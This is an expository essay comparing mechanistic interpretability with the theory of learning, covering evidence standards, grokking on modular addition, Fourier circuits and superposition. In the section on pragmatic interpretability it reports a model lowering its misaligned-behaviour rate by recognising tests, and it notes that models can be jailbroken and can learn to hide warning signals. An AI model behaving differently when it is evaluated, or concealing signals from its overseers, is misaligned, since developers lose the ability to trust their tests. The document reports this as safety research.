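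Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to derive quantitative statements from the basic description of training. The account of the Mary-and-John circuit doesn't do that, because it starts from the finished weights and describes the heads in words. Simon and colleagues think it natural that interpretability is mostly qualitative, since meaning is hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it.

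Theorists leave out detail on purpose. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. Leaving out detail is sensible unless you care about that detail. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post from August 2025, recommends looking for simple, universal laws of language models, as physicists would. A commenter objected that a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safety training, and that a variable averaged over millions of parameters can't reveal this. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000, fixing those answers changes its overall error rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

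Interpretability researchers can study that one prompt, but they can easily claim too much from what they find. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence with a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association.* A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that the information is present.
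- *Intervention.* Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the edit works on the tested prompts, but not that it targets the only refusal mechanism or that it will work on new attacks.
- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse. This is a claim about a single run, and it needs further assumptions before it applies to other prompts.

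Evidence from a lower step doesn't establish a claim on a higher one, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often write as if it does. A sparse autoencoder and the written descriptions of its features show only associations. Automatically generated descriptions can score well even when the structure they describe is random. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour comes only from that circuit.

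*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an association can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a model translates English into Spanish, and its training data contains only male doctors and no men in other professions. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could represent "doctor" or "male". The neuron is harmless if it represents "male", but if it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. More sentences of the same kind can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to find or write sentences about female doctors or male nurses. The paper also cites a real case in which a "refusal" feature found with chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

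Theorists face a similar problem when several theories predict the same measurement. Many explanations of scaling laws imply that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, so observing a power law doesn't show which one is right. Simon and colleagues propose the harder test of predicting the exponent before measuring it.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They link these to the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to analyse any computing system: its physical implementation, the algorithm it uses, and what it computes. Interpretability corresponds to the middle level, the algorithm, and connects the other two.

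The comparison is a useful reminder that researchers can study one system in several ways without competing, but it fits less well when applied to a particular network. In the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small computes the name that appears only once. Its algorithm is to detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other one. A particular set of heads with particular weights implements that algorithm. Wang and colleagues' study covers the algorithm and much of the implementation. Learning mechanics covers neither, because it doesn't try to recover the algorithm of any particular network. Theorists could predict GPT-2 small's loss at every step of training without knowing that it has name-mover heads.

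Marr's levels also describe a finished system, whereas learning mechanics studies how the system came to be. Simon and colleagues, echoing Naomi Saphra, compare training to evolution and hope that training will make sense of a network's mechanisms as evolution makes sense of anatomy. But biologists developed evolution, their unifying theory, within their own field rather than getting it from physics, and interpretability has no equivalent. If learning mechanics provides one, the two fields will be more closely related than physics and biology are.

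The analogy can also make interpretability look easier than it is. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Being closed and deterministic is an advantage, because a researcher can repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. But it is only partly true that people designed them, since engineers design the architecture and the training procedure but not the solution that training finds.

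The line between biology and psychology is also not very sharp. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that scientists usually begin with a behaviour to explain, and that unusual errors can help identify the algorithm behind it. An interpretability researcher who ignores behavioural studies loses a good source of hypotheses.

### What is a mechanism, and what is a feature?

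Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Interpretability researchers use the word less consistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it at OpenAI in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. When the researchers studying circuits turned to language models in 2021, researchers in language processing had already been probing and ablating them for years.

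Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current uses of the term:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew out of Olah's work and AI safety
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

The label on a paper may therefore indicate who wrote it but little about its evidence. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which would require a complete causal pathway from input to output. Even the well-known induction head would not meet it. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so a model given "ABABA" predicts "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the head's output into a prediction.

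The most developed formal proposal is *causal abstraction*, from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. As Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it, a simple causal model can explain a network if it is a faithful simplification of the network's true causal structure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal and then adds the third. One way to test this is as follows:

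1. Pick the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6. The subtotals should be 3 and 9.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the chosen activations with their values from the second.
4. Check the output. The simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, the network isn't using those activations in the way the researcher thought. If it is 15, they probably carry the whole answer to the second sum. For an exact abstraction, the network has to match the simple model after every such swap:

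network's output after a swap = simple model's output after the matching swap

This is stricter than ordinary activation patching, which usually measures how far the output moves towards the right answer. But the definition doesn't specify which activations or which simple model to try, and several simple models may pass the same test.

"Feature" has even more meanings. Williams and colleagues note that it sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes to what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is any subspace of a layer's representations, whether or not it means anything. A random direction is therefore a feature under their definition, but not under that of Barez and colleagues, which requires a feature to have a causal effect. Theorists use "feature learning" to mean any change in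 a network's internal representations, so they can prove that a network learns features without identifying any.

In practice, interpretability researchers rely on working assumptions to decide where to look. Simon and colleagues list four, and each could turn out to be wrong:

- *Linearity* means that features correspond to directions in activation space. A counterexample would be a property that the network uses but that no direction captures, perhaps because the network stores it in the length of a vector. One warning sign, which Joshi and colleagues mention, is a direction that predicts a property accurately but doesn't reliably change behaviour when researchers push the activations along it.
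- *Locality* means that researchers can trace features and circuits to particular components. It would be wrong for a behaviour that depends a little on almost everything, so that no small set of components is enough to restore it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to neurons and heads with several unrelated roles and to representations that span layers.
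- *Sparsity* means that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The evidence against it would be a network whose activations researchers can rebuild accurately only by switching on a large share of the dictionary for almost every input.
- *Compositionality* means that complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones. It would fail if a component's role changed so much with the state of the others that nobody could describe it separately. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are a mild case, because their role depends on whether the name movers work, but a researcher can still state the rule in a sentence.

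These assumptions are hard to test one at a time. A standard sparse autoencoder depends on both linearity and sparsity, so if it reconstructs the activations badly, either assumption may be wrong, or the autoencoder may be poorly trained. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when each assumption should hold, and some theorists have begun to derive linearity from the statistics of the data.

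Few researchers write formal definitions at all. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a paper from July 2026, audited 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 questions about each paper:

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
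|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Claims to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model | 56% |
| Emphasises theory | about 20% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | about 17% |
| Formally defines an objective for explanations | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The theory was mostly about side issues. The audit also covers much more than mechanistic interpretability, which was the topic of only 19% of the papers, although concept-based methods, an overlapping category that includes sparse autoencoders, accounted for 31%. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). The 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% figure for formal definitions, so the exact share of papers with definitions is uncertain, but such errors can't explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

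Moshkovitz and colleagues also reply to an argument much like LeCun's, that methods can come first and theory later. They say that benchmarks showed clearly which deep learning methods worked, but that explainability has no such signal, so more methods may only add to the confusion. Their criticism applies to tools meant to help users, not to research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

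### Full understanding or useful results

Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. For example, one item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may split into several narrower ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues think this looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. This is a good answer when two decompositions differ only in their level of detail, but not when they predict different results from the same intervention, because then at least one of them is wrong.

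*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm, and favors judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, made a similar change around the same time. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

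Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best version of this direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The result is useful without a full account of the mechanism, but it is still evidence from an intervention. The team acknowledges that ruling out side effects of the edit is a main difficulty in such work.

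The team's experience with sparse autoencoders partly prompted the change. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them more accurate for a given level of sparsity, but didn't know what a smaller error would mean unless it reached zero. It learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on autoencoder items would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It considers full reverse engineering far off, partly because features may be spread across layers and because networks compensate when researchers disable a component.

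In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao argues that if you don't know why a safety method works, you can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

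Gao also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. One test replaces a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. Gao takes the zero as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could equally conclude that the goal is far away.

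Researchers have made some progress on the weaker tests. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team used new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret, and Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder.

One commenter argued that people can't fully understand a model because it inherits more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter asked why the approach shouldn't be called pragmatic if its real aim is only to answer specific questions more reliably. Another replied that the ambitious approach should stay useful for longer. Training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas a developer who understood the cause could fix it.

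Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticised both the earlier approach to interpretability and the pragmatic one. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, who had left interpretability out of the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, welcomed the post and called the earlier approach's disappointing results entirely foreseeable. Another commenter worried that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss the deepest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how theirs would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly criticises judging work by a chosen downstream metric. The team responds to this kind of objection by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

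The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans, and Barez and colleagues count them as only two of six orientations in the field. The research organisation Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) belongs to the ambitious camp but says that full reverse engineering is neither necessary nor sufficient for its safety goals. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* describes a programme that uses statistical physics to look for a better definition of "feature". PrincInt will test the programme's tools on practical tasks, such as detecting hidden backdoors, and on synthetic datasets whose true structure is known.

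## What does each field find when both study the same small network?

Both fields have studied modular addition, or addition on a clock face, more closely than any other task. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 12. Researchers write p for the number of hours, usually choose a prime, and number the hours from 0 to p − 1. There are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so they can check a network on every one.

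The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, a list of p digits in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from the sums.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of this kind, each showing the results of one operation, such as addition or division modulo 97. They trained each network on some of the cells and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, on division, the network trained on half the cells and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

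The delay gets longer as the training set gets smaller. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. One table gave the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When the networks were trained on 25 to 30% of its cells, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The networks failed on some tables. For example, they never generalised on x³ + xy² + y in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the cells.

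Grokking is an unusually clean case of the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised with random labels. The network fits its training set at both step 1,000 and step one million, but it has learned the rule only by the later step, so training error can't explain the difference. Power and colleagues found one clue when they plotted the output weights of networks trained on addition: the numbers sometimes formed a circle.

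### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and took the finished network apart. It adds a and b like this:

1. Place each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
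2. Add the two angles, using the school identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines. Going past a full turn does no harm, which is why angles suit clock arithmetic.
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by the angle wc and take the cosine. The result, cos(w(a + b − c)), is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. Repeat at several frequencies and add up the results.

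The last step matters because, at any single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

The first evidence was that the weights were periodic. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the network's representation of its inputs. Later parts of the network used five of those six. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation.

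Periodic weights could still be a by-product of some other calculation, so they also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. When they replaced the 433 neurons' activations with the values their formulas predicted, the loss rose by only 3%. Leo Gao recommends this kind of test for larger models. Finally, they deleted the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

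### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how much the network relied on them. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network's scores keep only the key frequencies. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the scores keep everything else. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the run went through three phases:

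- *Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.* Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.* Training and test loss hardly move. But restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to depend on the Fourier algorithm.
- *Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.* Test loss suddenly drops as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removes what remains of the memorised solution.

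The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual process. The general algorithm is already in the network before the jump, but "noise" from the memorised solution interferes with it, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the result.

Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from theoretical work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022 after proving that training would gradually amplify a particular mechanism on a different task. Barak's group based its measure on the theory, while Nanda's found one by inspecting a network.

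The measures are limited because a researcher needs the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen. The measures also don't automatically work for other operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies tracks progress on modular addition, but that an imbalance between sines and cosines is a better sign for multiplication.

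### One sum worked in full

A simpler network lets researchers follow the arithmetic to the end. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all 529 sums on the 23-hour clock. After training, each neuron's input weights traced a wave of a single frequency as the input number went from 0 to 22, and its output weights traced a wave of the same frequency. The output wave's phase, meaning how far through its cycle it starts, was twice the input wave's. Together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and at each frequency their phases were spread evenly across the full cycle.

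If φ is the input phase, and each neuron squares its input, the neuron adds this much to the score of answer c when the network has to add x and y:

[cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ)]² × cos(wc + 2φ)

Expanding the square produces the product of two cosines, which is what the network needs to add angles. It also produces terms that depend on φ. These have different signs in different neurons, so they cancel when you average over all the phases. What remains at each frequency is

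½ [cos(w(x + y − c)) + ½ cos(w(2x − c)) + ½ cos(w(2y − c))]

The first cosine is largest at the right answer. The other two are largest at twice x and twice y, which are wrong unless x and y are equal.

Now add up all 11 frequencies with equal weight. A cosine term adds up to 11 if the expression in its inner brackets is zero on the 23-hour clock, and to −0.5 otherwise. For 3 + 5, the scores are:

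| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | ½ × (11 − 0.25 − 0.25) | 5.25 |
| 6 (twice 3) | ½ × (−0.5 + 5.5 − 0.25) | 2.375 |
| 10 (twice 5) | ½ × (−0.5 − 0.25 + 5.5) | 2.375 |
| Any other | ½ × (−0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) | −0.5 |

The false peaks at 6 and 10 never go away, but training can make them harmless by enlarging the weights. Multiplying all the scores by five raises the lead of 8 over 6 from 2.875 to about 14.4, which makes the network's probability for 8 more than a million times its probability for 6.

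The real network that He and colleagues trained used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of squaring. ReLU is half x plus half the absolute value of x, and the plain x part cancels across neurons. They checked this by swapping the function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute values or squares, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, the same as guessing on a 23-hour clock.

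### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why training produces waves. Other weights without this structure would also get every sum right, and *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example. The paper then uses an idea from the theory of generalisation to explain why training does not produce such solutions. If training includes a very weak penalty on the size of the weights, the solution with the lowest total loss is close to the one with the largest margin, relative to the size of its weights, between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

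For modular addition with squared activations, a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum with one term per frequency, and each term is the product of three wave strengths, one for each input and one for the output. Suppose the squared strengths in each of these three sets of weights can sum to at most 1. If all the weight is on one frequency, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the squared strengths are split evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the total is only 0.71. A neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues proved that in every network with the maximum margin, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

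Their experiments agree with the theorem, although the proof relies on an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes. With squared activations and this penalty, nearly all of each neuron's strength ended up at one frequency. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, around 90% did. The theorem fits Nanda and colleagues' transformer less well, because that network used 5 frequencies rather than all 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports more generally that simple networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

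Margin maximisation describes where training should end up but not how it gets there. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the route for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that it is too small to affect the output. How fast it grows depends on its utility:

U = average over inputs of (neuron's output × remaining error)

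Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction with the highest utility, and eventually one grows large enough to become active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further. This changes the remaining error, and the neurons that are still dormant repeat the process on the new error. The loss falls in steps, as it does in the deep linear network, which Kunin and colleagues treat as a special case.

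For modular addition, they represented the number *a* by a fixed pattern shifted by *a* places. The theory predicts that the network should learn the strongest wave in the pattern first. They tested this on addition modulo 20 with a pattern made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The minimum time before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength multiplies this minimum by eight. But in the standard version of the task, the input encoding contains every frequency at equal strength, so the theory predicts no order.

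In that case, chance decides. A neuron with small random weights contains a little of every frequency, and He and colleagues analysed how these grow. Write α and β for the strengths of one frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and D for its misalignment, the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. Early in training,

dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

A perfectly aligned frequency grows at full speed, one misaligned by 60° grows at half speed, and one misaligned by more than 90° shrinks. Growth also speeds up as the strengths increase, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. D also moves towards zero, which produces the doubled phase. If all the frequencies start at the same strength, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. In experiments with random starting strengths, a higher starting strength also helped.

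He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because each neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights. An earlier hint of this appeared in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), where Nanda pointed to a video by Eric Michaud. The video showed the untrained network along the axes on which the circle would later form, and the numbers were already in a rough circle.

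This analysis still begins by splitting the weights into waves, which you would only do if you already knew that waves mattered. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* and derive the waves from the data instead. If the first number is 3, the second numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on give the answers 3, 4, 5 and so on, which is a shift by 3. Other first numbers give other shifts. Early in training, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Waves are therefore the common eigenvectors of all the shifts, and each frequency evolves separately.

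The same paper also tests the simplified equations directly against a real network of 50 neurons on a 7-hour clock. About half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Only three frequencies are possible on such a small clock, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. A better test was a new operation, XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and marks the digits where they differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the method predicts patterns of +1s and −1s instead of waves, and trained networks developed those patterns.

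These four explanations rest on different assumptions:

| | Activation | Loss | Starting weights | Data | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Squares | Cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty | Not needed, as it describes only the end point | All sums | Why the best solution has one frequency per neuron |
| Kunin and colleagues | Squares | Squared error | Very small | All sums | The order in which frequencies appear |
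| He and colleagues | Squares | Cross-entropy | Very small, with all frequencies equally strong | All sums | Which frequency wins in each neuron |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | Smooth, with a squared term | Cross-entropy with weight decay | Very small | All sums, with an error estimate for partial and mislabelled data | Why the patterns are waves |

(Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers. It penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability.)

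The assumptions aren't always realistic. According to He and colleagues, squared activations often make training unstable in practice because a few neurons outgrow the rest. Kunin and colleagues have not proved that their step-by-step description matches gradient descent in general, and for modular addition they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Even so, four derivations with different losses and methods reach compatible conclusions, so the waves are unlikely to depend on any one of these simplifications.

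### Why the jump comes late

All four derivations assume training on the complete table of sums. This leaves no held-out sums to test on, so grokking cannot occur. The theory of why networks learn waves is therefore more developed than the theory of why they sometimes learn them late.

Weight decay has the most direct evidence behind it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks took longer to grok with less weight decay and didn't grok without it or some other form of regularisation. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained on 80% of the sums, some of which they deliberately mislabelled. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and got 0% of the test sums right. With a little, it got nearly all the test sums right but also reproduced the wrong labels. With more, it ignored the wrong labels and still generalised. With too much, it learned nothing. They explain these results by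 a survival threshold, meaning that a frequency has to grow fast enough to outpace the decay.

But weight decay can't always be necessary, because Power and colleagues' best-known run didn't use any. They did train on small random batches, which add noise that can have a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues also cite an argument that instabilities in the optimiser may act as a hidden form of regularisation.

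In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, training loss drops and stays low, while test loss drops and then rises again. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data straight away, but it generalises only once its weights have shrunk to the size where test loss is lowest. Using this account, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

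Nanda and colleagues' run fits this account, because the weights shrank while the circuit formed and shrank faster during cleanup. A run by He and colleagues, with 75% of the sums on the 23-hour clock, doesn't fit so well. Test loss fell sharply while the weights were still *growing*. He and colleagues divide this run into three stages:

- *Memorisation.* The network fits the training sums. Frequencies are already competing within each neuron, but the winner is mixed with a lot of noise. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, only because this network treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as identical. It gets every test sum wrong unless the reversed version was in the training set.
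- *Fast generalisation.* The loss pushes the weights up while weight decay prunes the losing frequencies, and test loss drops.
- *Slow generalisation.* From about step 10,000 there is little loss left to reduce. Weight decay takes over, the weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps towards 100%.

Weight decay matters here because it changes which waves the weights contain, and the total size of the weights is a poor indicator of which waves those are. This account comes from measurements of a training run, and He and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

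Other theorists, including Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, describe grokking as a move from lazy to rich training. At first the network fits the training sums by reweighting random features that don't reflect the order of the numbers, and later it learns features that do. Yuandong Tian proposes a three-stage version, in which neurons learn features independently after the lazy stage and then begin to interact. Weight decay could still be important in these accounts, because it could push the network out of the lazy regime. But in both Nanda's and He's runs, the features began to form well before test accuracy jumped. Any move from lazy to rich training in those networks therefore came before the jump, which was mostly cleanup.

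Grokking in general can't require feature learning, either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden features to learn, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples. They suggest that it may be possible in any model where the search for a solution depends on both error and complexity. This seems broadly right. Delayed generalisation needs a bad solution that the model reaches quickly, a good one that it reaches slowly, and some pressure that keeps favouring the good one after the training error has gone. The source of that pressure can vary from case to case.

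### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that use waves don't all use them in the same way. Zhong and colleagues' *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found. It also showed that different training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism, the "pizza", as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts.

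The clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles exactly. The pizza algorithm first adds the two positions on the circle, which gives the direction of their midpoint from the centre, and that direction indicates the answer. This works well when the two numbers are close together on the circle and badly when they are nearly opposite, because the midpoint is then too close to the centre to give a clear direction.

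The 512-neuron network has the same weakness, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of 3 + 5, the two numbers are at positions 18 and 7 on the 23-hour circle at frequency 6. These positions are almost opposite, and the neurons at that frequency respond with about 0.5% of their full strength. At frequency 11, the numbers are at positions 10 and 9, and the response is 98%. A network that works like this needs several frequencies so that at least some of them respond strongly to each pair.

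Finding waves in the weights isn't enough to tell the two algorithms apart. One test is to keep the sum fixed and change the gap between the numbers, for example by comparing 3 + 5 with 1 + 7. At any one frequency, the clock algorithm's scores stay the same, while the pizza algorithm's scores change.

Later researchers have tried to find a common description. *A Toy Model of Universality* treats each number as an operation, such as a rotation, and addition as doing one operation after another. The same description covers other tasks, such as combining rearrangements of a set of objects. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that the different circuits for modular addition are all versions of one abstract algorithm. The clock and the pizza are the same in a description that includes only placing numbers on circles and combining several frequencies. But they make different predictions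 about the effect of the gap between the two numbers, so at most one can be right about a given network.

### From clock arithmetic to other tasks

Modular addition is the best example of the two fields helping each other. Interpretability researchers found a specific structure in trained networks, which gave theorists something definite to derive. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain Nanda and colleagues' findings, and the later theories extend that work. The division of labour wasn't perfect, since the theorist Andrey Gromov also wrote down explicit weights for such a network in 2023. Besides justifying the findings, the theorists predicted the order of the frequencies and the patterns for XOR. Other researchers have used detailed accounts of these networks to prove bounds on their accuracy.

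The task is also about as favourable as possible. Mathematicians have long used waves to study clock arithmetic, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise the algorithm, and theorists had the tools to analyse it. Even small changes to the task make things harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* notes that not every modular operation has a known algorithm to look for. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking gets weaker as the sum grows from two numbers to five. The derivation from data statistics is the most promising way to go further, because nobody has to know the algorithm in advance. But it works only if the statistics for different inputs share the same eigenvectors. Addition and XOR have this property because of their symmetry, and there is no reason to expect it of ordinary text.

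Nanda later wrote, in a comment on the 2022 post, that people often overrate the result, and that its main value was to prove that reverse engineering a network is possible at all. The techniques were "super specific" to modular addition, and even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret. Nanda also thinks people read too much into grokking, which is fragile, since a network generalises at once with slightly more data and only memorises with slightly less.

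Nanda hoped that the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add, and there is some support for this. Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that observed similar Fourier features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Existing theories can't yet explain why these features appear, because the models learned about numbers from ordinary text and not from a complete table of sums.

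## Why would a network store more concepts than it has neurons?

Each neuron in the networks that learned modular addition came to respond to a single frequency, but neurons in image classifiers and language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network hard to understand, because knowing that this neuron is active doesn't tell you whether the picture contains a cat.

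The usual explanation is superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap, so each neuron takes part in several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained why training would produce this overlap, despite the confusion it causes between features, in a network small enough to analyse completely.

### A toy model

The input, x, is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means that few features are active at once. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

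h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

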